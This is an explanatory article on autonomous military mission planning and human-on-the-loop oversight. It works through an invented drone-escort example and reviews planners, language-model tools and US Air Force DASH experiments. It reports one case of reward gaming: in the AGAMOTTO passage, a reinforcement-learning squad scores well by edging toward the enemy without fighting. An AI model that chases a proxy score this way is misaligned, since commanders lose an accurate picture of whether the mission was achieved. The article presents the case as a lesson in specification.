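# Autonomous mission planning and human-on-the-loop oversight in defence

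## Background: how military plans are made and supervised

Mission planning means deciding which forces do what, where and when to reach a military goal. Traditionally, staff officers gather information and draft several candidate plans, known as courses of action, and a commander picks one. Computers have helped with the bookkeeping for decades, and some programs now also draft and revise the plans. These autonomous planners work without a person specifying each step, while a supervisor with authority to intervene watches them. Militaries describe this supervisor as "on the loop" because the planner proceeds unless someone stops or redirects it.

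In an invented example, a navy supply ship has lost its engines and is adrift off a coast used by fishing boats and, occasionally, armed raiders. Three drones must protect it until a tug arrives in six hours. They fly from the ship's deck, and each carries enough fuel for four hours in the air. All three have cameras and loudspeakers, and one also has a weapon. A planner gives each drone a task, such as searching a stretch of water or inspecting a boat, and reassigns the drones when, for example, a new radar contact appears or a camera breaks. One officer supervises from a headquarters ashore and can overrule any assignment. The armed drone fires only on the officer's order.

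### How a staff makes a plan

A military plan sets out a force's objectives, the actions it will take to achieve them and their effects, and the resources it has. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) calls these ends, ways and means. The written plan contains a sequence of phases, a mission for each subordinate command, a main effort, a reserve, and a table that coordinates the timing of everyone's actions. It also includes branches, which are alternatives for use if events unfold differently than expected.

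NATO staffs produce a military plan in seven steps. US Army officers follow nearly the same sequence, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* sets out for junior leaders.

Planning begins when a higher headquarters issues a directive setting out the mission. The staff works out how much time is available and, as a rule of thumb, uses no more than a third of it to reach the commander's decisions, leaving the rest for subordinate units to plan and prepare. Any time the staff saves goes to these units, which is one attraction of fast planning software.

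Mission analysis comes next. The staff takes a fact, asks what follows from it, and then asks what to do about it. NATO gives the example of a seaport that can handle little traffic. Large heavy forces could not deploy through it quickly, so the plan needs an advance party to enlarge the port's capacity, and other ports in case that fails. When facts are missing, the staff may make an assumption if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. It may not assume that a difficulty, such as an enemy capability, does not exist. The analysis produces a short statement of who does what, when, where and why. In the drifting ship example, the statement is that the three drones keep armed boats away from the ship until the tug arrives, so that the crew survives.

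The staff then drafts courses of action, starting with the enemy's. Intelligence officers describe the most likely enemy course of action and the most dangerous one. Off the coast, the most likely might be a single boat that comes close to see whether anyone is on guard, and the most dangerous might be two fast boats approaching from opposite sides at once. Next, the staff drafts its own courses of action. One plan keeps two drones far out at all times for early warning. Another keeps one drone in the air close to the ship and the other two ready on deck. A third keeps all three far out until the tug comes.

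Each draft has to pass five tests:

- Feasibility: can the force do this with the time, space and resources it is likely to have?
- Acceptability: are the likely gains worth the cost in casualties, resources and harm to others?
- Completeness and compliance: does the draft answer who, what, when, where and why, and does it follow doctrine?
- Exclusivity: does it differ enough from the other drafts to make a comparison useful?
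- Suitability: does it accomplish the mission and follow the commander's guidance?

The staff repairs or rejects any draft that fails one of these tests. The third drone plan fails because keeping three drones up for six hours takes eighteen flying hours, and three drones with four hours of fuel each have only twelve. The first plan needs all twelve hours, and the second needs six.

The staff tests the surviving plans in a wargame, playing each one against the most likely and the most dangerous enemy replies. If two boats attack in the fifth hour, the distant pair of drones will see them early but have hardly any fuel left for a chase. The close plan gives less warning but keeps more fuel in reserve. According to NATO, the results neither validate nor invalidate a plan, and staffs should read them as pointers to risk and opportunity. The staff then compares the plans, using the same criteria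 and weights for each. The comparison can be in free text, words like "good" and "bad", scores or ranks, whichever the commander prefers.

The commander decides, using the staff's recommendation and personal experience and judgement. He or she can accept a plan, modify it, merge two, or order a new one, and should explain the choice and its risks. The staff then writes the detailed plan and the orders, and keeps revising them after the operation begins because conditions change and the adversary makes its own decisions. Most of the drone planner's work is revision. It may reassign the drones dozens of times before the tug comes into view.

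### Intent, rules of engagement, command and control

When a plan no longer fits events, subordinates fall back on the commander's intent, a short statement of the mission's purpose and desired end. At a minimum, NATO wants it to state the purpose of the main activities, whether they run together or one after another, which risks the commander does and does not accept, and how all this relates to the objectives of the level above. It must also respect the law and be clear about protecting civilians. The officer's intent for the drifting ship might read: "Keep the crew alive until the tug arrives. We can accept losing a drone but not harming a fisherman." A human drone pilot who lost radio contact could act sensibly on those instructions. This is the idea behind mission command, in which commanders set the intent centrally and leave the execution to people further down. For software, somebody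 has to turn the same words into goals and limits that it can compute with.

Rules of engagement are orders that state when and how troops may use force. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations*, they cover the circumstances, conditions, degree and manner of its use, and conduct that others might take as provocative. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political decision-making body, authorises the rules. A commander at any level may request a change, giving reasons, but cannot make it alone. The rules do not limit the right of individuals and units to defend themselves against an actual or imminent attack.

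Some member states' laws do not allow deadly force to protect property. Once the crew had left the drifting ship, an officer from one of these states might have to let raiders loot it, while an officer from another state might not. A planner with a single setting for "defend the ship" would be wrong for one of these officers.

Command and control means a commander's authority, responsibilities and activities in directing and coordinating forces and in carrying out orders. NATO describes command as "an intrinsically deliberate, human activity" and ties it to personal responsibility and accountability. Control is a narrower authority, covering part of what subordinate organisations do. A staff often exercises it for the commander by checking that the operation is going the right way and correcting it if not. On these definitions, a program that moves drones from one task to another performs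 some of the control, but the officer ashore still holds command, even while the program is making all the assignments.

### Software that recommends, software that executes, and weapons

"Autonomous" can refer to three quite different things in military use, and public argument often runs them together.

Decision support systems only inform or advise, for example by recommending a plan, and a person makes the formal decision. A recent example is Optimized Cross Domain Swarm Sensing, a program the U.S. Navy uses to plan missions for groups of unmanned aircraft. Before any drone moves, it runs thousands of simulations to find the best combination of drones, sensors and arrangement for a goal at sea.

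Other software carries out a task it receives. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's command for aircraft and their systems, described a test in which a simulated F/A-18 fighter led a group of real BQM-177A drones and directed them to defend designated patrol locations. When simulated enemy aircraft tried to move in, the drones responded by themselves, following those directions, but they did not decide which locations to defend.

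An autonomous weapon, finally, is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once switched on. A single aircraft may carry all three functions. Sending the armed drone to inspect a boat is planning, and the drone finding its own way there and circling is execution. If the drone classed the boat as a raider and opened fire, it would be an autonomous weapon, and the officer's rule about firing exists to prevent this.

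Which kind a program belongs to depends on who or what acts on its output, not on its subject matter. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, programs matched weapons to targets, which sounds like the third kind, but they only proposed options. An officer involved told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that a person still had to check whether each option was viable. The distinction is hardest to maintain when a tired officer approves a hundred recommendations a night, in two seconds each, even though they are formally still recommendations.

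### From DART to language-model agents

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, grew out of a planning initiative at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 1990. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United States had to move an army to the Gulf, and the command responsible for military transport needed help quickly. The command's concept of operations for DART is dated 30 October 1990, the first user's manual is dated 16 November, and planners were using the software that winter.

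*Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) explains that every large plan depended on a huge database of movements, and that creating or changing this database often took longer than the crisis it was meant for. DART put the database on the planner's own workstation, together with a map, graphs and a fast transport simulation. People still wrote the plan, but they could use DART to check whether the ships and aircraft could carry it, look for errors, ask what-if questions, and change the plan and simulate it again. Berliner and colleagues wrote that a round of this had often taken days and now took minutes. They were contractors describing their own system, not reporting a controlled comparison, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if they exaggerated somewhat. They added that the main limit on analysis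 was now the planner's ability to use the tools.

A separate program, ADANS, scheduled the airlift in the same war because the airlift was so large. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* reports an average of more than 100 missions a day. Each mission was typically a three-day round trip through seven or more airfields, and each needed an aircraft, crews and support in the right places.

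Drones prompted the next step, because a small team directing many vehicles cannot plan routes and assign tasks fast enough by hand. Cummings, How and colleagues tested a planner for a network of unmanned vehicles searching for, tracking and neutralising targets, with people on the loop. This setup is a close real-world parallel to the drifting ship. Such planners are faster than people but can be brittle, meaning they may fail to respond to events that arise during the mission. In the experiment, human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%.

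All these programs work with quantities such as tonnes, hours and distances. But much of a headquarters' work concerns motives, alliances and partly reliable reports, and is done in prose and conversation. Researchers turned to large language models, AI models trained on text, because they can process such material. A British project that ran from 2021 to 2024 built prototype aids for planners and tried them on a historical case, the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943. One aid listed the parties with an interest in an issue the planners were discussing and described each party's view of it, with the source passages alongside, and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce an answer.

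Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, in *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, chose this level of planning because it depends on tacit knowledge, judgement and creativity, which are difficult to codify and therefore hard for machines. They put the human planners in the lead and judged the aids by whether they were useful, reasoning that a complex situation has no correct plan to measure against. The trial provides little evidence of how much such aids would help a working headquarters. Both former military planners who took part belonged to the research team, team members stood in for unfinished parts of the software, and the model they tested, Falcon 40B, is now several generations old.

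The US Air Force was again seeking speed in 2025, when it ran a series of experiments on software for battle management, the minute-by-minute direction of a fight. In the third, seven development teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that, in under a minute, the tools produced courses of action that took account of risk, fuel, time and routes. People made the final decisions, and the aim was to work out many options but carry through only some, so that a commander could still switch when the situation changed.

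Language-model agents combine language models with conventional planning programs. An agent is a language model that uses tools and takes steps by itself, so it can read an order in plain English, pass the routes and fuel figures to a planning program, check the result and try again. Developers combined the two because a language model on its own can write a persuasive plan that can't be carried out, such as one that keeps three drones in the air for six hours when each has fuel for four.

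## How a machine planner produces a plan

Before a planning program can work on a mission, someone must define the problem by specifying a starting situation, the available actions, a goal, constraints and a quantity to minimise. The program can then search for a plan using several families of methods, which differ in speed, in how much human knowledge they need, and in whether they can guarantee anything about the result.

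### The planning problem

The program represents a situation, or state, as a list of facts, such as "drone A is on deck" and "nobody has inspected the eastern boat". Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are facts that it adds to the list or deletes from it. "Launch drone A" requires that A is on deck and has fuel. It deletes "A is on deck" and adds "A is in the air". In general:

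new state = (old state − deleted facts) + added facts

A plan is a sequence of actions that ends with every fact in the goal true. Each action's preconditions must hold when the action begins, and other constraints must hold throughout. For example, every drone must always have enough fuel to return to the deck. Plans are usually compared by adding up the minutes, fuel or risk of their actions. Some planners search for the valid plan with the lowest total, while others stop at the first valid plan they find, which is often sensible when time is short, such as when a boat is approaching.

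Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains that a PDDL problem has two files. The first defines the types of object, their possible relationships and the actions, and the second lists the specific objects, the starting state and the goal. The officer's headquarters could write the first file once for its drones and a new second file for each mission.

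The simplest planners try actions from the starting state, compute the states that result, and continue from there. With ten possible actions at every step, there are ten billion ten-step sequences, so practical planners estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore those that appear closest first. The simplest version of the problem also assumes that the starting state is fully known, that one thing happens at a time, and that every action has exactly its listed effects, none of which is true off the coast. A planner can attach probabilities to effects instead, but it then needs a response for each possible outcome, which makes the problem larger still.

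### Breaking a mission into subtasks

Giving the program the procedures people already use can shrink the search. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts with a large task, such as "guard the ship until the tug arrives", and splits it into smaller tasks until a drone can do each one directly. People write the rules for splitting tasks, which planning researchers call methods. A method for "investigate a contact" might be to divert a drone that is in the air with an hour's fuel to spare, film the contact and report. If there is no such drone but one is ready on deck, the planner launches that one instead.

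*SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011) describes the procedure for one well-known planner of this type. The planner picks a task that doesn't have to wait for any other. If an action can accomplish the task directly, the planner adds the action to the plan and updates the state. If not, it picks a method whose preconditions hold and replaces the task with the method's subtasks. When it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another method. Because it plans steps in the order they will happen, it can track the state at every point. In a delivery example, it reserves a truck for one package before planning for the next, so the next package gets a different truck. The same bookkeeping would stop the planner from assigning one drone to two radar contacts.

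Planners with such built-in procedures have quickly solved problems orders of magnitude more complicated than those typically solved by planners given only the actions. But somebody has to write the procedures correctly. A mathematical proof shows that SHOP2 will find a correct plan if its methods and actions can produce one. Judges at a planning competition in 2000 nevertheless disqualified its predecessor, SHOP, from two test domains, because it gave wrong answers after its team made mistakes in describing those domains by hand.

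Military plans also need estimates that a task network doesn't supply. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that turned a rough concept for a tactical operation into a detailed plan. It switched constantly between planning, scheduling, routing, and estimating enemy action, losses and consumption. These steps have to run together because each affects the others. For example, a longer route burns more fuel, and a refuelling stop changes the schedule.

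### Optimising an assignment

At some point in the guard mission, three jobs come up at once. Someone has to search a patch of water to the north (task 1), inspect a fishing boat (task 2) and identify a fast radar contact (task 3). Drone C is the armed one. The planner has this table of the minutes each drone needs:

| | Task 1: northern water | Task 2: fishing boat | Task 3: radar contact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
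| Drone A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Drone B | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Drone C | 8 | 9 | 11 |

A greedy planner chooses the pair with the shortest flight time, then the shortest of those that remain. It assigns A to task 1 for 4 minutes and C to task 2 for 9, which leaves B with task 3 for 12, a total of 25 minutes of flying. The best assignment takes 22 minutes, with A on task 2, B on task 1 and C on task 3. Moving A off its quickest task adds two minutes, but moving B to task 1 saves much more because B is slow at the other two tasks.

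The planner sets a variable *x* to 1 for each drone-task pair it uses and to 0 for the others. It then minimises the sum of minutes × *x*, with each drone getting one task and each task getting one drone. There are six possible assignments with three drones and more than two quintillion with twenty, but a method known since the 1950s finds the optimum without listing them all. Harder versions, in which drones visit several places or must arrive together, can still be too difficult for an optimiser to solve.

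The best plan also depends on what the planner is set to minimise. Sending A to task 3, B to task 1 and C to task 2 takes 23 minutes of flying, one more than the minimum, but finishes the last job after 9 minutes instead of 11. If the officer most wants to know quickly what is out there, the 23-minute plan is better.

The table does not show that low cloud covers the northern water, where task 1 is. Drone B's sensor cannot see through the cloud, though the other two drones' sensors can. The 22-minute and 23-minute plans both send B to task 1, so both fail. Of the four assignments that send B elsewhere, the best take 25 minutes, and one of these is the hurried plan that the optimiser had improved on.

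The optimiser correctly found the minimum of a table that assumed every drone could do every job. A plan that is optimal in the model can still be useless in practice, and optimising can even make an error in the model more damaging. If the table omits an option's drawback, that option looks better than it is and is more likely to end up in the plan. The hard part is finding out about the cloud. Once someone knows, they can easily fix the plan by setting the variable for B and task 1 to zero and running the program again.

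### Auctions among vehicles

The calculation above needs one computer that knows every drone's times. Radio links fail, and enemies jam them, so designers often want the drones to divide the work among themselves. They can do this with an auction, in which each task has a penalty in minutes that starts at zero. A drone adds each task's penalty to its own flying time for that task, picks the task with the lowest sum, and raises that task's penalty until its next-best task would be equally good.

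Suppose A bids first. Task 1 takes it 4 minutes and its next-best task 6, so it bids 2 for task 1. For B, task 1 now costs 5 plus 2, which is still better than 10 for task 2. B raises the price to 5 and takes the task from A. At that price task 1 would cost A 9 minutes, so A bids 3 for task 2. For C, the three sums are now 13, 12 and 11, and it takes task 3. The drones have found the 22-minute plan without any of them seeing the others' times. (Real auctions add a small minimum raise so that ties cannot stall them.)

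*Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) explains that this kind of auction gives the best answer when the cost of two tasks for one vehicle is the sum of their separate costs. Often the costs don't add up this way. For example, inspecting two boats a mile apart costs little more than inspecting one. In such cases, an auction can produce arbitrarily bad plans.

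*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents a method for dividing tasks among vehicles that can each take on several. Each vehicle lists the tasks that suit it best and exchanges bids with its neighbours. When two vehicles want the same task, the better bid wins. Choi and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions about how vehicles score tasks, the fleet always settles on an assignment without conflicts, and that the quality of this assignment cannot fall below a known minimum. This holds even when the vehicles have conflicting information about the situation. The method became standard, but it treats tasks as independent. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) proposes bidding on groups of nearby tasks instead.

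An auction can produce a plan that has no conflicts but doesn't match actual conditions. If drone B's software has no data on the cloud, B submits a valid bid for task 1 and wins it.

### Simulation and reinforcement learning

The methods so far work only when the planner knows in advance how much each action will help or harm the mission. But the effect of placing a drone in front of two fast boats depends on what the boats do next. A planner can estimate that effect by simulating each candidate plan many times, with chance events and an opponent's moves, and averaging the results. If a plan succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, its true success rate in that simulator is probably between 50% and 70%. More runs narrow this range, but they don't correct errors in the simulator, such as boats that move too slowly.

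Reinforcement learning uses the simulator to find the plan as well as to test it. The program tries actions, receives points for their results and gradually changes its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, so as to collect more points. It aims for the largest value of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ* is a number slightly below 1, which makes earlier rewards count for more. Programs trained in this way have beaten the best human players at several games. In combat simulations, according to *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025), they had yet to outperform people or programs with hand-written rules, and methods that worked on a small scale often did badly on a larger one.

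*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes the US Army Cyber Institute's attempt to produce plans for a small unit within the few hours such units have to plan. A squad of about ten simulated soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a digital copy of a training village in California. The program ran at 50 times normal speed on a single computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. It earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy killed, and lost similar amounts for its own dead. It also earned 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy.

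After 3.8 hours, within Corbett's six-hour limit, the rewards had levelled off at a fairly high value, but the squad had killed no enemies and lost no soldiers. Corbett attributes this to the program settling early on routes that were better than similar ones and never finding the much better routes that a leader might plan by hand. The scoring may also have contributed. An episode lasted up to 5,000 steps, so a squad that made a decision at each step and kept edging closer could collect up to 10 points without fighting, about as many as for wiping out ten enemies. Four changes to the training set-up also failed to produce a satisfactory plan. With one of them, the squad killed about one enemy per episode but lost one soldier every two episodes.

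As in the cloud problem, the program did what the points rewarded, but the points described the mission poorly. Corbett now proposes starting with the leader's own plan and letting the program improve it, but this is untested. The simulator was already useful for the simpler task of replaying a leader's planned route to estimate movement times and the range at which the squads would meet. It could not show soldiers taking cover inside buildings or calling for artillery.

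### Language models that draft plans

These methods all start from a formal description, but a language model can start from a headquarters' own documents. It can write the plan itself, translate the documents into a formal problem for another planner, or act as an agent that calls a route finder or a simulator.

Some language models can now solve planning problems, after years of good evidence that language models could not plan. Corrêa and colleagues tested models on 360 new problems from eight domains of a planning competition. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, so it was not relying mainly on familiar words. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

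Conventional planners still did better on Rovers, the domain closest to the drones because it involves managing the work of several vehicles. They solved 28 to 34 of its 45 problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. They also ran on one processor core, usually for seconds, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips. The problems required only a valid plan, not the best one, and left out timing and numerical quantities such as fuel.

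Reading staff documents is a separate difficulty. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve staff documents, and asked for a mission analysis. Another language model marked the results against 1,257 requirements written by experts, and the best model met 62% of them. The test included no briefs by human staffs, so it doesn't show whether a staff would do better or worse.

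Together, the sixteen models in the main comparison met 58% of the requirements whose answer was in one document, 49% of those that needed several documents, and 33% of those that a planner had to infer. Six in ten failures were omissions. In the coastal example, the weather report might mention the cloud, while an equipment list mentions the weakness of B's sensor. If a model didn't connect the two, its plan would contain no false sentence for a reader to catch.

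### COA-GPT

In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory introduced a system of the same name that uses a language model to draft courses of action. The system takes the mission objective, a description of the terrain and lists of friendly and enemy units, as text or as an image of the map. The prompt also contains relevant military doctrine, so nobody has to retrain the model. Within seconds, the model drafts courses of action, each with a written explanation and a command for every unit. The commander reads them and can reply in ordinary language, for example that the helicopters should wait until the bridges are secure, and the model revises the plan.

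Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II adapted to represent Army units. The friendly force had to cross a river by its bridges, defeat the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The game carried out each plan and counted casualties on both sides. Overall, COA-GPT did better than reinforcement-learning programs, which needed long training for the scenario.

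The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models behind them are several generations old and a game is an easy test. But the sequence of drafting, simulating and correcting is still in use. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project, applies language models to planning for whole theatres of war. In July 2026 the Army tried COA-GPT at Project Convergence, its series of large experiments with new technology.

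*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese project, automates more of this sequence. It divides the drafting among programs that propose routes, estimate their results by simulation, and coordinate bombers and fighters. A rule-based checker looks for violations, such as an aircraft firing more missiles than it carries, and sends them back to be fixed. The project then tests the finished plan against a simulated opponent that predicts where the aircraft will fly. The system's plans succeeded in 61% of runs, compared with 49% for the best plans from a language model working alone.

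The choice of opponent made a much larger difference. On the easier scenario, one language model's plans succeeded 67% of the time when a general-purpose language model directed the defence, but 4% of the time against the trained opponent. A simulated success rate is of little use to a commander who doesn't know which opponent the plan was tested against.

### What a planner can prove

To prove that a plan obeys a constraint, a program has to cover every way the plan could unfold within the model. Simulation only samples. If a thousand runs contain no violation, the true rate could still be about three in a thousand. The methods compare as follows:

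| Method | What it can prove | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional search and task networks | Every finished plan obeys the written constraints | That the description matches the world |
| Exact optimisation | The same, and that no cheaper plan exists in the model | That the costs are right or complete |
| Auctions | No two vehicles end up with the same task, under stated assumptions | Limits that the bidding rules leave out |
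| Simulation | Nothing about all cases; it estimates how often a plan fails | That rare failures never happen |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing by itself | How the policy acts in unfamiliar states |
| Language model alone | Nothing | That the plan is valid, or that a valid plan doesn't exist |
| Language model with a formal checker | An accepted plan obeys the rules the checker holds | That the rules are the right ones |

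Language models and formal checkers work well together because checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a separate validation program and discarded those that failed. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also uses the checker to improve the plan. A language model writes the plan as a diagram of steps and branches. Before any step is carried out, a verifier must prove that each tool will receive acceptable inputs, that the plan can't get stuck halfway, and that every path through it obeys the rules. If a proof fails, the model receives the specific fault and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

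One of their examples is an airline's rule that, before cancelling a booking, an agent must confirm that the passenger hasn't flown. In logical form, every cancellation must follow a successful check of the same booking. The drones could use a similar rule that, before a drone is assigned to an area, a check must confirm that its sensor works in the current weather there. The verifier would then reject the 22-minute plan before take-off, even though the table of minutes doesn't include cloud.

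The language model may still depart from its plan, or run out of attempts before the proof is complete. A monitor therefore checks each action just before it happens and blocks any that break a rule. When an action is blocked, the plan gives the model another way to proceed. On 207 tasks, none of them military, the system never broke a rule, while the best alternative complied at most 93% of the time. Its task completion rate was also 5 to 44 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the test. A language model drafted the rules, and people then checked them against the policy clause by clause. The guarantee depends on the quality of that human check, because the monitor cannot enforce a rule that was left out.

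Some instructions, such as "don't frighten the fishermen", are harder to state formally than "keep 500 metres from the fishing boat". *U-Define* (2026) treats the first kind as soft constraints and the second as hard constraints. A formal checker tests the plan against the hard constraints, and a second language model judges how well it respects the soft ones, though that judgement is not a proof. Another model translates the plan into the checker's notation, and a translation error could lead the checker to approve a plan that differs from the one the user reads.

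### Replanning, and what the officer approved

A plan fails during execution when an outside event or someone else's action removes a precondition of a later step, as *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) explains. The planner can then repair the damaged part, plan again from scratch or abandon the goal, which may mean handing the problem to a person.

*Plan stability*, by Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, compared repairing an existing plan with planning afresh and argued for keeping the new plan close to the old one. Stability matters because other people have arranged their work around the plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reports that in Fox and colleagues' runs on one set of driving problems, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the plan's first step, compared with 66.0% for fresh planning.

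Tewari puts a price on this. Leaving out the chance that a revision fails, the three choices are worth:

- Repair: *V* − *Δ* − *c*ᵣ − *σD*ᵣ
- Plan afresh: *V* − *c*ₚ − *σD*ₚ
- Abandon: *W*

*V* is the value of the best plan now available, *Δ* is how much worse the repaired plan is, and *W* is the value of giving up or calling a person. Each *c* is the value lost to computing the revision, and each *D* is the number of actions it changes. The organisation using the planner sets *σ*, the penalty for each change. If every *c* is zero and a fresh plan saves two minutes over a repair but changes three more assignments, the fresh plan is worth choosing over the repair only when *σ* is below 40 seconds per change.

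The shape of a plan also affects how much needs checking when an action fails, because every action that depends on the failed one must be checked too. In a single chain of six actions, a random failure means rechecking 3.5 of them on average, including the failed one. If three drones instead carry out two actions each, independently of one another, the average is 1.5. In Tewari's mathematical analysis, repair is better after shallow damage and a fresh plan after deep damage. Fast software is making replanning easier, and Tewari also shows that once it takes almost no effort, the only reason left to keep an old plan is that other people depend on it.

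The officer ashore is one of those people. She approved the 22-minute plan, in which A inspects the fishing boat, B searches the north and the armed drone C goes to the radar contact. Once the planner accounts for the cloud, it finds two valid plans of 25 minutes. In one, A and B swap tasks and C still goes to the radar contact. In the other, all three drones change tasks, and C goes to the fishing boat. A planner that compares plans only by time rates the two equal and may choose either. The officer had said that she could not accept harming a fisherman, so she would probably not choose the plan that sends the only armed drone to the fishing boat.

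If the planner needs her consent for each change, she may have to approve dozens of plans before the tug arrives. If it can proceed without her consent, her approval of the goal, the constraints and the measure of cost also covers whatever plans the software derives from them, most of which do not exist yet. Her headquarters could set a high penalty for moving the armed drone, or require her consent for any new task it is given, but either change has to be in the software before the cloud arrives.

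## When a machine-made plan is good enough

A headquarters can judge a machine-made plan by three standards. The plan is valid if it breaks no stated rule. It is viable if the force could carry it out with the time and resources available and under existing conditions. It is faithful to intent if it serves the purpose behind the order. A plan can meet one standard and fail another, and each standard needs a different kind of check.

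Suppose the drifting supply ship starts to take on water in the fourth hour. The crew leave in a lifeboat, and the current carries it away. The planner's written goal is that no boat comes within two kilometres of the ship without a drone inspecting it, so the planner keeps one drone in the air near the ship and two ready on deck. The plan is valid, because no drone flies too close to a fishing boat or fires without the officer's order. It is viable, because the drones have enough fuel and working cameras. But the officer wanted to keep the crew alive, and nobody is watching the lifeboat. A human pilot who knew her intent would have followed the lifeboat. The planner's goal covers only the ship because the crew were still aboard when it was written.

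A formal checker can establish that a plan is valid, but its viability also depends on facts that may be missing from the plan, such as the cloud that blinded drone B's sensor. Fidelity is even harder to check, because checking it requires knowing what the order was for. NATO staffs ask whether a draft follows the commander's guidance, but guidance written before an event may not cover it, just as the officer ashore had said nothing about lifeboats.

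How good a plan needs to be also depends on whether people review it before it is carried out. A staff can correct a flawed draft. But if the planner sends assignments straight to the drones, they will carry out the flawed plan unless the supervisor steps in.

### DASH-1 and DASH-2

The US Air Force's 2025 experiments compared people and software mainly on speed and viability. Each experiment, called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), ran for two weeks at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Programmers from companies and the Air Force built tools for battle managers and tested the tools with them in simulated combat.

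Each round dealt with one kind of decision. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that an Air Force model divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management. DASH-1 was about recognising what needs action, DASH-2 about choosing a weapon for a target, and DASH-3 about building a full course of action.

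In DASH-1, American and Canadian personnel fought one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, officials reported that with AI the staff made decisions seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. The officer in charge said the machines' errors were comparable to human error. The run with AI came second, so practice may explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it.

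DASH-2 followed in July 2025, with six company teams and one military team. The battle managers worked through 45-minute simulations in which their side's aircraft entered enemy territory, struck and left. They could choose from Air Force weapons, Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities.

People made three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software made ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that this was 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who by then led the experiments, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure, a sixteen-fold speed-up (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). The two figures probably measure different things, but either would be a large gain.

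The quality of the plans is less clear. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the experiments, told reporters that some of the machine-made plans were not completely viable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that one fault was proposing infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense called the errors subtle and reported that the programmers had not had time to build in checks.

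The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, is more positive. It reports that the software was as accurate as people after only two weeks of development, and that a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

Both accounts can be true, because the official one is about how often the software was wrong and Claude was describing the kind of errors it made. People and software could make the same number of errors but of different kinds, and a battle manager might easily fail to notice that a weapon suits the target but not the weather. The official account also gives no error rate for people, so "on a par" could mean that both did well or that both did badly.

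Equal error rates also produce very different numbers of bad plans when one side makes many more plans. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A 30% error rate would make 1,800 of 6,000 solutions faulty. The tools ranked their solutions according to the commander's intent and the situation, so an officer would not read them all. The error rate among the top few matters much more to her than the average, but neither the official account nor DefenseScoop's gives it.

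Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's purchasing of command systems, argued for limiting what the software does, at least at first. He told a conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that experienced operators still have a fairly good intuition for what the answer to a narrow task should look like. The choice of a weapon for one target, for example, is much easier to judge at a glance than a plan that coordinates a bomber, its tankers and a cyber attack.

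### DASH-3

DASH-3 moved on to plans of this kind. According to the solicitation for companies, listed on BidNet Direct, the software had to start from a target and a weapon already matched to it, work out what other support the attack needed, and build a web of events that ended with every participant in a suitable position. For example, a bomber might have several possible approaches, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, reconnaissance and suppression of air defences.

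Henley reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The best software reached 97%, and the tools could produce a plan in under a minute. The organisers did not observe any hallucinations (fabricated outputs). But Ashley Nguyen, a US Air Force first lieutenant who took part, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point.

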